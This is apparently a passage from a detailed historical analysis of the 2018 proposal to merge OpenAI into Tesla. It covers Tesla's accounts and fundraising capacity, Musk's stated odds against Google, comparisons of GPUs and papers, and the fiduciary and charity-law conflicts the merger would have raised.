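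All of these problems also apply to Tesla to some extent. OpenAI's researchers would have had to help build a product there too, a self-driving car, which would have taken up their time for years. Tesla also had investors, and Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk in September 2017 that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission. Karpathy's best defence is that Tesla already had factories and customers, so OpenAI's people would have needed to supply only the neural networks, which they knew how to build.

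Karpathy dismissed other large companies in one sentence, writing that attaching OpenAI to one of them ("Apple? Amazon?") would fail because of "an incompatible company DNA". He did not explain the phrase. There is a little evidence for it in Apple's case. In February 2016, Brockman had told Musk that Apple was "a bit desperate" and was offering AI researchers $550,000 in cash, but that he didn't think anyone good was accepting. Apple may well have been an unattractive home for a research laboratory then. Neither Karpathy nor the other founders seem to have written anything similar about Amazon.

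Karpathy did not mention Microsoft, although it had a clearer connection with OpenAI than Apple or Amazon did. The stated aim of its 2016 draft terms for providing OpenAI with cheap compute was to speed up deep learning on Azure, its cloud service, so it already had a commercial reason to work with a leading laboratory. In late March 2018, eight weeks after the email, Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in investing in OpenAI and seemed willing to do so just for access. Karpathy probably could not have known that in January, but it suggests that he gave up on other companies too quickly.

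Karpathy's "company DNA" argument also requires Tesla to be compatible with OpenAI. OpenAI later wrote that its team did not want to work at Tesla. Karpathy had moved from OpenAI to Tesla himself and may have assumed that his former colleagues would be happy to follow.

### The rocket

Karpathy compared the plan to a rocket to explain why Tesla was a good fit. A rocket's first stage lifts it off the ground, and the second carries the payload on towards orbit. He wrote that Tesla had already built the first stage, which consisted of the supply chain for the Model 3, its cheaper mass-market car, along with the car's onboard computer and permanent internet connection.

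The second stage would be full self-driving, based on large-scale neural network training, and OpenAI's expertise could "significantly help accelerate" it. Karpathy expected a working system in about two to three years, between early 2020 and early 2021. Tesla could then sell a lot of cars and trucks and use the money for AI research.

He also did not say why the computer and the internet connection mattered. He most likely meant that Tesla could send new driving software to cars it had already sold and use their data to train the next version. A new company would have had to build and sell the cars first.

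Karpathy had some evidence that OpenAI could help, because he had worked on Autopilot with its researchers in 2017. The first stage was less complete than he suggested, because Musk was still struggling to increase Model 3 production.

Karpathy gave no reason for the forecast of two to three years, and the whole plan depended on it. At a talk in June 2025, reported by Electrek, he recalled that a friend at Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, had given him a ride in a self-driving car in 2013. So when he wrote to Musk, he knew that Google had demonstrated such a car more than four years earlier and still was not selling one, which should have made him cautious about a short deadline. He was far less confident at the 2025 talk than in his email, and warned against believing that self-driving was solved.

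Karpathy planned to pay for the research out of sales, so the money would come only after self-driving worked. Until then, Tesla would have had to support OpenAI's researchers from its existing funds while some of them worked on cars. Karpathy suggested no other source of money if self-driving came late. In OpenAI's later account, Musk instead offered a budget of $1 billion right away.

### How much would Tesla have had to be worth?

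Karpathy thought that if Tesla did all this really well, it could raise its market capitalisation (the total value of its shares) to "high O(~100K)". Engineers use O loosely to mean "on the order of", so O(~100K) is roughly 100,000. He gave no unit, but he was most likely counting in millions of dollars, as companies often do in their accounts. That would make 100K equal to $100 billion, and "high" would mean several hundred billion.

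Smaller units do not make sense, because Tesla was already worth tens of billions of dollars. The figure would be $100,000 in plain dollars and $100 million in thousands of dollars. Several hundred billion also fits Karpathy's argument, because he had just described Google as an $800 billion company.

Karpathy then wrote that Tesla could "use that revenue" for AI, but he was referring to market capitalisation, which is what investors would pay for all the shares. The company does not receive that money. Tesla could have paid for the research in two ways, and he did not say which he had in mind.

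Tesla could have funded the laboratory from its profits, as "cash cow" implies. If the laboratory cost $0.5 billion a year, Tesla would have needed profits of about $20 billion for that cost to be as small a share of its profits as DeepMind's was of Alphabet's. Assuming, only for illustration, a profit of $2,000 per car, Tesla would have had to sell ten million cars a year to earn that much, and 250,000 just to cover the laboratory's costs.

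Tesla could instead have sold new shares. At a market capitalisation of $500 billion, new shares worth 1 per cent of the company would have raised $5 billion, enough for ten years of spending at the rate Karpathy estimated for DeepMind. This would have been much easier, since investors only had to believe that self-driving was coming. But Tesla would have been raising money on the promise of a future product, which Karpathy had advised against doing at OpenAI.

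### Did it have to be Tesla?

Karpathy argued for Tesla by ruling out alternatives, so his conclusion depends on which ones he considered. He considered donations, a for-profit OpenAI with its own product, and a tie to Apple or Amazon. Musk had already ruled out the ICO. Karpathy's list omits Microsoft, investors who would wait years for a product, and at least two other options that people around OpenAI had raised. One was a path Brockman sketched in July 2017, in which OpenAI would go from a nonprofit to a for-profit and eventually, with no date given, to a government project. Another was for Musk to pay much more himself. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, published by OpenAI, Zilis dismissed that idea because Musk would not risk his personal money or give up on Mars.

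Karpathy was more careful than Musk. He called Tesla "the most promising option I can think of" and closed by saying he could not see an alternative. Musk turned that into "the only path", and told Sutskever and Brockman that this was Karpathy's opinion as well as his own. The difference is fairly small, since Karpathy plainly had no other plan to recommend, but his failure to think of one in an evening is weak evidence that none existed.

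His stronger points show that OpenAI needed far more money than donations were likely to bring in, and that a large company could supply it. That made Tesla a reasonable candidate. It would have been the best one only if self-driving had arrived roughly on schedule and sold very well, and if Tesla had had enough money in the meantime to pay for both the cars and the research.

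## Could Tesla have paid for OpenAI in 2018?

Tesla could have paid for OpenAI in 2018, but only with investors' money, because it was losing money. On 7 February, six days after Musk emailed Sutskever and Brockman that Tesla was the only path, Tesla (2018) reported a net loss of $2.24 billion for 2017. Musk presumably knew roughly what the accounts would show when he wrote the email, since he ran the company and the financial year had ended a month earlier.

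### Tesla's accounts

These figures come from the results that Tesla published for 2017 and Tesla (2019) published for 2018, in billions of dollars:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.76 | 21.46 |
| Net loss | 2.24 | 1.06 |
| Research and development | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| Cash from operations | −0.06 | 2.10 |
| Capital spending | 3.41 | 2.10 |
| Free cash flow | −3.48 | about zero |
| Cash at year end | 3.37 | 3.69 |
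| Debt at year end | 9.63 | 10.63 |

Capital spending is money spent on factories, machines and other things that last for years. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending, a rough measure of what a company could spend on something else. Press reports often gave Tesla's 2017 loss as $1.96 billion, which is only the part borne by Tesla's own shareholders. Outside investors in its solar-energy funds bore the rest.

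Tesla's free cash flow in 2017 was −$3.48 billion, but the company ended the year with almost as much cash as it had at the start because it raised $4.41 billion from lenders and investors. It had not made a full-year profit since going public in 2010, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

### The strain of the Model 3

The Model 3 made Tesla's money problems much worse before it eased them. Tesla started delivering the car in July 2017 but delivered only 1,542 in the last three months of the year, or about 119 a week. Its target was 5,000 a week by the end of June 2018. Problems on the battery production line in Nevada, and later on the final assembly line in California, held up the work. Tesla also lost money on each early Model 3 because it spread the running costs of its factories over very few cars.

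Tesla's worst period was the first half of 2018, just after Musk had pressed OpenAI's founders to join the company. Its free cash flow for those six months, calculated by subtracting the second half from the annual total, was about −$1.79 billion, and it had about $2.2 billion in cash left at the end of June. Tesla then reached its production target and made a profit in each of the next two quarters. Its free cash flow in the second half was about $1.79 billion, which almost exactly offset the first.

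Musk later said that Tesla had come within "single-digit weeks" of death and had been "bleeding money like crazy", according to Axios' *Elon Musk says Tesla came "within single-digit weeks" of death* (2018). Tesla's accounts support the remark about losing money better than the one about single-digit weeks. At the average rate of cash burn in the first half, $2.2 billion would have lasted about 32 weeks.

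But a company can fail well before its bank balance reaches zero. At the end of 2017 Tesla owed its suppliers $2.39 billion and held $854 million in customers' deposits, so it could have run out of cash much faster if suppliers and customers had lost confidence. It also had to repay about $1 billion of debt, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Elon Musk says Tesla was weeks from death*, which also reported that Tesla had denied being in financial trouble at the time. Musk probably exaggerated how close Tesla came to failing, but the danger seems to have been real.

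An expensive AI laboratory would have strained Tesla's finances further. If Tesla had spent $500 million on one in the first half of 2018 without raising more money, it would have had about $1.7 billion in cash at the end of June. At the same rate of spending, it would have ended the year with about $2.7 billion, with $2.57 billion of debt and lease payments due in 2019.

### Sales, profit and selling shares

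Karpathy's phrase "that revenue" can blur three different things:

- Sales, or revenue in the strict sense, are what customers pay. Tesla's were $11.76 billion in 2017.
- Profit is what remains after the company has paid its costs. Tesla had none.
- A share sale brings in money from investors, who receive part of the company in return. Tesla can do this without making a profit, as long as people think the shares will be worth more later.

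For every $100 of sales in 2017, Tesla spent about $81 on providing the goods and services it sold, $33 on research, selling and administration, and $4 on interest. After some smaller items, it lost about $19. Higher sales alone would not have paid for OpenAI, because Tesla's net loss nearly tripled that year even though its revenue grew by 68 per cent.

A cash cow is ordinarily a business that earns steady profits and needs little new investment, so its profits can be used elsewhere. Alphabet fits this description well. Tesla in 2018 was nearly the opposite, because it was growing fast and needed outside money to build its factories.

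Karpathy's plan relied on later profits from full self-driving, so this does not refute it, but it made the earlier years much harder to pay for.

### The case for Tesla as a fundraiser

Tesla was very good at raising money from investors who were willing to wait for a profit, and this is a better argument for the proposal than any income from cars. Its *Definitive Proxy Statement* of February 2018 reports that its market capitalisation had grown almost 35-fold since 2010, from about $1.6 billion to more than $55 billion. The company had about 168.9 million shares in January, and the price on 7 February was $345.00, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Is Driving Tesla Earnings* (2018). That makes Tesla worth about $58 billion, roughly five times its yearly sales.

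Musk made a similar point in November 2017, when he told Brockman that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week. In Brockman's notes, which OpenAI released, this remark comes after Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash contributions and said that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion.

He also asked whether Brockman had seen Tesla's financials, presumably as a joke about the company's poor finances. The notes date from 6 November, three days after Tesla filed its report for a quarter in which its free cash flow was −$1.42 billion.

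Musk's boast was plausible. Tesla had raised $1.8 billion from a debt sale earlier that year, and in early 2018, around the time he emailed the founders, it raised another $546 million from notes backed by lease payments on its cars, according to BNN Bloomberg (2018). In 2016 it had raised $1.70 billion by selling shares to the public. The accounts do not show how long any of these sales took, but $1 billion was well within what Tesla could raise.

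However, much of this money could not have paid for research. Lease payments backed the $546 million of notes, and Tesla's solar funds had energy systems that brought in money from customers. An AI laboratory with no product would have had no such income to offer a lender. Tesla could still have borrowed on its general credit, but its interest costs were already $471 million in 2017, about a third of what it spent on research and development. Selling shares would have suited a laboratory better, because Tesla would not have had to pay the money back.

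### What $1 billion a year would have cost

The $1 billion budget that OpenAI says Musk offered would have equalled about 73 per cent of Tesla's research and development spending in 2017 and about 30 per cent of its cash at the end of that year. Counting all of it as a cost in 2017 would have increased Tesla's net loss by about 45 per cent, to $3.24 billion. Tesla's existing research budget already paid for the engineers, prototypes and factory tests that it needed for its vehicles and energy products.

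Paying for the laboratory with new shares looks much easier. The sum has three steps:

1. At $345 a share, Tesla would have had to sell about 2.9 million new shares to raise $1 billion.
2. It already had about 168.9 million shares, so the total would have grown by about 1.7 per cent.
3. Someone who owned 1 per cent of Tesla before the sale would have owned about 0.983 per cent afterwards.

This loss of ownership share, called dilution, would have been small. Even if Tesla could only have sold the new shares at a 10 per cent discount, its total number of shares would have grown by about 1.9 per cent. By comparison, the average number of Tesla shares had risen by 8.6 per cent between the last quarter of 2016 and the last quarter of 2017.

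Repeating the share sale every year would have diluted shareholders further. At the same price, ten years of $1 billion budgets would have increased the number of shares by about 17 per cent, reducing a 1 per cent stake to about 0.85 per cent. In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately". If that meant $3 billion, Tesla would have had to issue new shares equal to about 5 per cent of its existing total every year. Shareholders might have accepted this if the share price had been rising quickly, which would also have reduced the number of new shares needed.

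Investors' opinion of the plan would probably have mattered more than the dilution. A 2 per cent fall in the share price would have cost shareholders about $1.2 billion, more than a year of OpenAI's budget. But the price could also rise quickly, and a 3.3 per cent gain on 7 February alone added about $1.9 billion to Tesla's value. If investors had believed that OpenAI's researchers would bring self-driving closer, the share price might have risen enough to cover the purchase, but if they had seen it as Musk's private project, Tesla might have had to sell its shares at a much lower price.

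OpenAI also needed much less than $1 billion in 2018. Brockman's upper limit for the year was $150 million, which was about 4 per cent of Tesla's cash, or new shares worth about 0.26 per cent of the company. Tesla could have paid that even in a bad year. It is doubtful whether it could have kept raising billions for AI while also paying for new factories.

### How reliable was the money?

Tesla might have found it hard to raise money for AI when it also needed money for cars. Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2018), its annual report for that year, warned that the company might be unable to raise more money when needed, or at all. Companies often include such warnings, so this is weak evidence of trouble, but it describes the main risk in the plan.

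Tesla raised little money from the markets in 2018. It sold no shares to the public, and its main borrowing brought in only $37 million after repayments, compared with $2.41 billion in 2017. It is unclear whether investors would have refused or Tesla preferred not to ask. By the second half of the year, growing revenue and cost cuts had reduced its need for outside money.

Tesla's access to investors also depended heavily on Musk. Axios reported that his erratic behaviour, including a dispute with federal authorities, had contributed to a plunge in Tesla's share price. In the third quarter of 2018 he considered taking Tesla private, and the company spent $30.1 million on the settlement and legal costs of the case that followed. A private Tesla could still have raised money, but it would have lost the ability to sell shares on the public market, and that ability was the best reason to think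 it could pay for an AI laboratory.

### Musk's email to Gabe Newell

In November 2018 Musk made a stronger claim about Tesla's money in an email to Gabe Newell of Valve, who had given OpenAI $20 million, according to PC Gamer. In the text published by The Verge, Musk wrote that Tesla had cash flow "on the order of billions of dollars per year" for building hardware, which he hoped would have "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

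The claim is barely true of cash from operations, which came to $2.10 billion in 2018. Tesla spent slightly more than that on factories and equipment, leaving free cash flow of about −$3 million. Musk also wrote before the year was over, when Tesla's latest full accounts ran only to the end of September. In the 12 months to that date, Tesla generated $1.37 billion from operations and spent $2.56 billion on capital investment.

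Musk was probably thinking of the latest quarter, when operations brought in $1.39 billion. Four quarters like that would have brought in about $5.6 billion, and Tesla would have had money left over if its capital spending had stayed low. But in its annual report, Tesla planned to spend $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year on capital projects over the next two years. It expected its operations to cover that and its near-term debts, including $920 million of notes due in March 2019.

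It is also unclear what Musk meant by "hardware". If he meant cars and the factories that make them, Tesla did have billions to spend, but that spending would have helped against Google only if the cars had led to better AI. If he meant computers for training AI, most of the money already had another use. Tesla's accounts do not list AI spending separately, but its total research and development spending rose by only $82 million (6 per cent) in 2018, and its capital spending fell by $1.3 billion. Any new spending on AI that year was therefore probably far below the $1 billion that OpenAI says Musk had offered.

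## How far behind Google did each side think OpenAI was?

Musk admitted that Tesla would probably fail to match Google too. He favoured Tesla because he thought it had a small chance and OpenAI had none on its own, so his case depends on how far behind OpenAI really was and whether it could catch up another way.

Both sides thought OpenAI was behind Google. Altman testified in May 2026 that he almost didn't start the laboratory because Google seemed so far ahead, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. Musk told the staff at the launch in December 2015 that their rivals outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin". He added, "I like the odds," but soon became less optimistic.

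### Musk's odds, in order

Musk commented on OpenAI's chances at least eight times in the emails and texts in *OpenAI Email Archives* and The Verge's list of trial exhibits.

| Date | What the remark was about | Musk's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI prevailing over larger rivals | "I like the odds" | OpenAI recruits the most talented people |
| 19 February 2016 | DeepMind creating a "deep mind" | Probably above 10 per cent in two to three years, perhaps not above 50 | None |
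| December 2016 | OpenAI catching up with DeepMind | Concerned that it was "not on a path to catch up" | None |
| 31 January 2018 | OpenAI's position relative to Google | "Certain failure" | OpenAI stays on its current path |
| 1 February 2018 | A counterweight to Google through Tesla | "Small", but not zero | OpenAI takes the Tesla path |
| February 2018 | OpenAI becoming "a serious force" | "Little chance" | Musk focuses on Tesla AI |
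| November 2018 | Tesla keeping Google "honest" | He hoped for "at least a dark horse chance" | Tesla's cash pays for hardware |
| 26 December 2018 | OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google | "0%. Not 1%." | No dramatic change in execution and resources |

Only the remarks of February 2016 and December 2018 contain numbers, and they measure different things. The 10 per cent was the chance that a rival would succeed. Musk did not define a "deep mind", though he presumably meant a machine with general intelligence. He may have meant that DeepMind might have built one by 2018 or 2019, or that by then its chance of ever building one would have passed 10 per cent. Either way, the figure doesn't show what he thought of OpenAI's chances that year.

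Musk gave OpenAI a 0 per cent chance of being relevant, which is a lower bar than winning. This seems the gloomiest thing he wrote, but it came with a condition, as most of his verdicts on OpenAI did. "Certain failure" described the path OpenAI was on, and in the same email he named a major expansion of OpenAI as one way to leave it. His email of 1 February was harsher than it looks, because he called Tesla the only path that could even hope to compete, which ruled out an independent OpenAI, however well funded.

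### Did he say zero when he left?

In its March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that Musk chose to leave "saying that our probability of success was 0". OpenAI published no document from February 2018 containing that number. The written estimate of 0 dates from ten months later, after Musk had left the board.

Musk may have said it aloud. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were on the video call in which he announced his departure, and all three signed the post. But the one private message that seems to date from just after the call is milder: he told Zilis that OpenAI had "little chance" of becoming a serious force if he focused on Tesla AI. Altman's recollection also includes a condition. According to The Tribune's *Elon Musk thought that OpenAI would fail*, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that Musk expected OpenAI to fail and wanted total control "to turn it around", which implies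 that Musk thought it could still be saved.

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt made his point without the number by showing Musk his "lost confidence" email of November 2018 to Gabe Newell, according to The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won’t be the first to get to AGI*. The 2024 post is probably right about Musk's mood when he left, but its figure may come from December.

### Counting papers

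Musk sent the "certain failure" email by forwarding a message Karpathy had sent him 42 minutes earlier. Karpathy's message included a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had 83, followed by Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT with 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called the count "indicative" but imperfect, because not every company prioritizes publishing.

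The count included rejected papers, so it measured how much research people wrote up, not how good it was, and it depended heavily on the number of researchers. Karpathy's message gave no figure for OpenAI and did not mention DeepMind, the rival that worried Musk most. The four universities together had submitted between 80 and 120 papers, roughly as many as Google or more, but nobody in the emails seems to have worried about competition from Berkeley. According to Sutskever, universities had fallen behind for lack of compute, which a count of papers leaves out.

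One reader who commented on *OpenAI Email Archives* thought Musk had given too much weight to the paper count. Judging by the email alone, that is fair, but the chart probably didn't change his mind. More than a year earlier, he had told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake. He had also complained that OpenAI's sense of urgency was not as high.

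### Counting chips

Sutskever's July 2017 estimates are better evidence of a gap. By his figures, OpenAI had 600 GPUs, Facebook's laboratory had about 15,000 to 20,000, and Google Brain had about 100,000. DeepMind gave each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work, while OpenAI had about 11 for each of its 55 staff. The 5,000 GPUs Sutskever wanted would have given OpenAI only a twentieth of Google Brain's total.

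These were a competitor's estimates, though Sutskever had worked at Google and probably had a good idea of the scale. He also thought that running many experiments at once added little. OpenAI had room on its machines for two runs the size of Facebook's 256-GPU experiment and Google Brain had room for about 390, but by Sutskever's reasoning most of those 390 would have been of little use. So the ratio of 167 to 1 overstated Google's advantage in mid-2017.

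Sutskever expected the full five-a-side version of Dota 2 to need experiments at least ten times larger than the one-against-one version, and a laboratory with 600 GPUs would soon reach its limit. The GPU count left out other hardware. Each of OpenAI's Dota experiments used more than 1,000 CPU cores, which Sutskever said OpenAI had enough of, and Google was designing its own AI chips.

Sutskever thought OpenAI could close the gap. He expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. On that forecast, 1,000 new chips would do the work of Google Brain's 100,000 GPUs within two years, and a laboratory's existing stock would matter much less than what it could afford to buy next. He thought that enough of the cards one supplier was promising within two years could put OpenAI on "almost equal footing" with Google, and that exclusive access to Cerebras's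 chips would put it far ahead. These forecasts were very optimistic, since they relied on hardware that nobody had yet delivered. But they meant that the founders saw the shortage of chips as a problem that money could solve, and Musk's email of June 2017 about finding the "least expensive way" to remove the constraint suggests that he did too.

### Brockman's defence of OpenAI's record

Brockman replied to the chart on the night of 31 January. He wrote that OpenAI did not encourage its people to write papers, so it did not try to do well on that measure. He expected OpenAI to have the highest ratio in the field of accepted papers to people submitting them. He apparently had not checked, although Karpathy had included a link to the data. A laboratory can also have a high ratio but few papers. One with 4 accepted papers from 5 people has a higher ratio than one with 60 from 100, but a fifteenth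 as many papers.

He preferred to count working systems, and by that measure OpenAI was level with DeepMind. He wrote that the field's two major demonstrations of the previous five years were DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, chess and shogi, and OpenAI's Dota bot.

A demonstration is good evidence that a team can finish a hard project with a result outsiders can judge, but weak evidence of breadth, because a laboratory picks the problem it shows off. The Dota bot played a one-against-one version of a game that normally has five players a side, and a month before it beat the professionals, Sutskever had reported that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly". Brockman also did not count AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, as a separate demonstration, though elsewhere in the same email he cited it alongside Dota as proof that OpenAI's technical approach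 worked. Counting it would have made the score two to one.

His list of eight breakthroughs gives a more mixed picture. Google and DeepMind had produced three of them and OpenAI none. But Brockman also noted where the inventors now worked, and by that count OpenAI and Google had three each. Two of OpenAI's three were Sutskever's, so its standing depended largely on keeping him.

Their real disagreement was over how to measure OpenAI. Brockman asked Musk to rate its execution "relative to resources", counting what it had achieved with a small budget, while Musk compared it with Google outright. Both could be right. Musk's measure was the right one for judging where OpenAI stood, because an effective counterweight has to be strong in absolute terms. Brockman's was better for deciding whether to give OpenAI more money, because a team that does a lot with a little is the kind most likely to use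 a larger budget well. Brockman agreed "completely" that OpenAI had to change trajectory, and he admitted that it was losing people over pay.

### The exchange of December 2018

By the end of 2018 the two sides were still arguing about how far OpenAI was behind Google. On 17 December Altman sent Musk an update on OpenAI's work in games, robotics and language. He wrote that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years even with aggressive growth, and that he was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI was evidently renting machines from Google while wanting to counterbalance it. Musk replied "Sounds good" within five minutes.

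Nine days later he sent the 0 per cent email, which demanded billions a year and said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He added that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out when it published the email. The Tech Emails Files, an online index of the trial documents, gives the name as Demis, meaning Hassabis. Musk compared OpenAI to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which he said was hopelessly behind his own, SpaceX. The comparison is odd for an argument about money, because Bezos was one of the richest people in the world.

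Altman replied by asking to meet and discuss how to increase the percentage. He thought OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the capital it needed, but agreed with Musk that it was not executing fast enough. Musk wrote back that OpenAI would "only get further behind", that he was surprised this wasn't obvious to Altman, and that one should always overestimate competitors. They agreed to meet in Puerto Rico later that week.

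Musk had given the same advice about competitors in February 2016. It is sensible for planning, since a company that underestimates its rivals may relax too soon, but anyone who follows it will rate his own side's chances too low. The 0 per cent was probably partly a result of this. Altman later took a similar view to Musk's of how much money OpenAI needed, texting him in October 2020 that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars.

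### What is a small chance worth?

Papers and chips both measure things that money can buy, so a large gap in either was a reason to raise money, whether from Tesla or elsewhere. To justify folding OpenAI into Tesla, Musk also had to claim that every other source would fail, and the chart he forwarded is not evidence either way.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this claim. The numbers are invented, because Musk never put a figure on "small" in the published emails. Suppose that an independent OpenAI strong enough to balance Google is worth 100 points, that having no counterweight is worth 0, and that the Tesla route has a 5 per cent chance of producing a counterweight. The value of that counterweight depends on how much one minds the loss of independence. The expected value of a route is its chance of success multiplied by the value of the result.

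| Invented chance of success by other routes | Expected value of other routes | Best choice if a Tesla counterweight is worth 100 (expected value 5) | If it is worth 60 (expected value 3) | If it is worth 30 (expected value 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla |
| 2% | 2 | Tesla | Tesla | Other routes |
| 4% | 4 | Tesla | Other routes | Other routes |

If the other routes have no chance at all, as in the top row, Tesla is the better choice whatever independence is worth. This was in effect Musk's position on 1 February. Once the other routes have a chance of a few per cent, the choice depends on how much independence is worth, so two people who agree about the odds can reasonably disagree. In the middle column the better choice changes at 3 per cent, and nobody in 2018 could have used GPU counts to tell a 2 per cent chance from a 4 per cent one.

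The founders might also have rejected the top row, since Sutskever and Brockman had already refused terms that could leave Musk in sole control of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI under one person's control would be worse than no counterweight would give the Tesla outcome a negative value. If that value is −20 points, the Tesla route has an expected value of −1, and refusing is better even if every other route has no chance of success.

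The table also assumes that OpenAI had to choose one route, but Musk had suggested on 31 January that OpenAI and Tesla AI might both expand. If each had a 2 per cent chance by itself and a Tesla counterweight were worth 60 points, the two efforts would have a total expected value of about 3.2, slightly more than the 3 points from combining them. The best argument for combining them is that a laboratory may need billions of dollars a year to matter at all. In that case, two underfunded efforts might each have a chance of only half a per cent, and their total expected value would fall to 0.8.

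## What conflicts of interest did the proposal raise?

Putting OpenAI inside Tesla would have ended some conflicts of interest and created others. The people involved wrote about only a few of them at the time. Sutskever and Brockman raised Tesla's duty to its shareholders in September 2017, Zilis worried about her own position in spring 2018, and OpenAI cited Tesla's growing interest in AI when Musk left its board. OpenAI and its lawyers raised most of the rest during the lawsuit, including Tesla's use of OpenAI's researchers and its hiring of Karpathy, both in 2017.

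### Shareholders and a charitable purpose

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest instead of one's own. A company's directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe the duty to the charity and its purpose. OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which The Verge quotes, promised that its technology would "benefit the public" and stated that OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

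On 20 September 2017, about a month before Musk suggested moving OpenAI into Tesla, Sutskever and Brockman objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla because Tesla's duty to "maximize shareholder return" did not fit OpenAI's mission. If good AI chips had been scarce, for example, Tesla's directors would have had reason to use them for cars first, or to sell them to whoever paid most, including Google. The two men listed this among "a few smaller concerns", well below their fear that one person would control AGI.

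The objection is stronger for OpenAI than for a chip company, but the founders do not seem to have raised it with Musk again in writing. Brockman came closest on 31 January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity".

Musk had accepted similar reasoning a few months earlier. According to notes OpenAI released of a September 2017 call, Sutskever disliked pairing the nonprofit with an ordinary company because such a company was "not beholden", and preferred a new one "beholden to the mission". Musk agreed that this sounded better. Tesla was an ordinary company, so by that standard it was not a suitable owner for OpenAI.

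Sutskever and Brockman overstated the duty. American courts rarely overrule directors who can give a business reason for a decision, and Karpathy's plan had one, since OpenAI's research would help Tesla build self-driving cars. But the reason has to concern the business. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled in *eBay v. Newmark*, a dispute over the classified-ads site Craigslist, that directors of an ordinary company could not openly put a public mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. Tesla was then a Delaware company.

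The two duties would therefore have been compatible as long as AI research helped to sell cars, but would have clashed when safety or openness cost money. In its April 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI before it did. Tesla's directors could hardly have committed their shareholders' money to such a promise, especially if the project was DeepMind.

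### Selling a charity's assets

US law lets a charity sell its assets to a business if the buyer pays a fair price and the charity spends the proceeds on its purpose. Under federal tax law, an insider, such as a director, who gets more from a charity than he pays for owes a penalty tax of 25 per cent of the excess, and a further 200 per cent if he does not correct it in time. Musk, as a director, would have counted as an insider. Tesla probably would not have counted automatically, because that rule applies to companies in which insiders hold more than 35 per cent of the votes. Musk owned around 23 per cent of Tesla before he sold shares in 2021 and 2022, according to Electrek's *Musk's AI empire is unraveling* (2026).

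A fair price for OpenAI would have been hard to work out. It had net assets of $7.1 million at the end of 2017 and had already published much of its research. Its staff were worth far more, but the charity did not own them. Tesla could have paid a modest sum that looked fair given OpenAI's assets and then hired the people it wanted.

Directors who have nothing to gain personally should also approve the sale. If these directors compare prices and record their reasons, the tax authorities presume that the price was fair unless they can show otherwise. OpenAI would have struggled to find enough such directors. When Musk left, OpenAI (2018) listed the remaining board as Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky. If the deal had made Altman, Brockman and Sutskever Tesla employees, Karnofsky would have been the only one of the five directors, including Musk, without a personal stake.

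State attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf, because charities have no shareholders to sue if the directors sell too cheaply. OpenAI was a Delaware corporation operating in California, so both states could have examined a transfer, as they did when it restructured in 2025. Donors have much less say. Brunson, a law professor quoted by Fortune (2026), said a donor can get around the limits on suing a charity only by proving fraud, meaning that someone lied to him when he gave the money.

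Musk and the founders do not seem to have discussed any of this in connection with Tesla. But a much smaller overlap between OpenAI and another of his companies, Neuralink, caused trouble. The two shared OpenAI's San Francisco office. Musk, who was paying the rent, had written in 2016 that he wanted people to see it as a "Musk Foundation building" that might also house some SpaceX or Tesla staff. In November 2018 Greg Smithies, who ran Neuralink's finances, warned that OpenAI would probably be willing to sue if Neuralink did not pay something towards the costs, mainly because OpenAI's accountants needed the payment to pass nonprofit audits. Two months later Musk offered $250,000 for 2017 and $1 million for 2018. Transferring the whole laboratory to Tesla would probably have taken much more negotiation.

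### Musk on both sides

In a merger, Musk would have represented both the buyer and the seller. He was OpenAI's co-chair and largest donor, and Tesla's chief executive and largest shareholder.

Musk stood to gain from the deal. Tesla was worth about $58 billion in February 2018. If acquiring OpenAI had raised Tesla's share price by just 1 per cent, his 23 per cent stake would have gained about $133 million, more than three times the $38 million he gave OpenAI in total. This does not show that he proposed the merger for the money, since he had worried about DeepMind for years and would also have borne almost a quarter of the cost. But a charity's directors would normally want someone without such a stake to judge the offer.

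Tesla's other shareholders had the opposite worry, that Musk might spend their money on a private contest with Google. Some were already suing him over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar-panel company he chaired. He won that case in 2022. Buying OpenAI would probably have led to a similar lawsuit, whatever its merits.

Musk understood that he had less freedom at a listed company. In November 2015 he offered to let OpenAI's staff convert part of their pay into SpaceX shares, and added that he could do pretty much what he wanted at SpaceX because it was "private (thank goodness)". But in the same exchange he offered OpenAI "insane amounts of real world sensor data" that belonged to Tesla, not to him.

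Musk also found it useful to keep the two organisations apart. When he asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, for an early supercomputer in April 2016, he stressed that OpenAI was a nonprofit and "unaffiliated with Tesla". Huang promised OpenAI one of the first machines. Nvidia might have promised Tesla one too, but Musk evidently thought the distinction would help.

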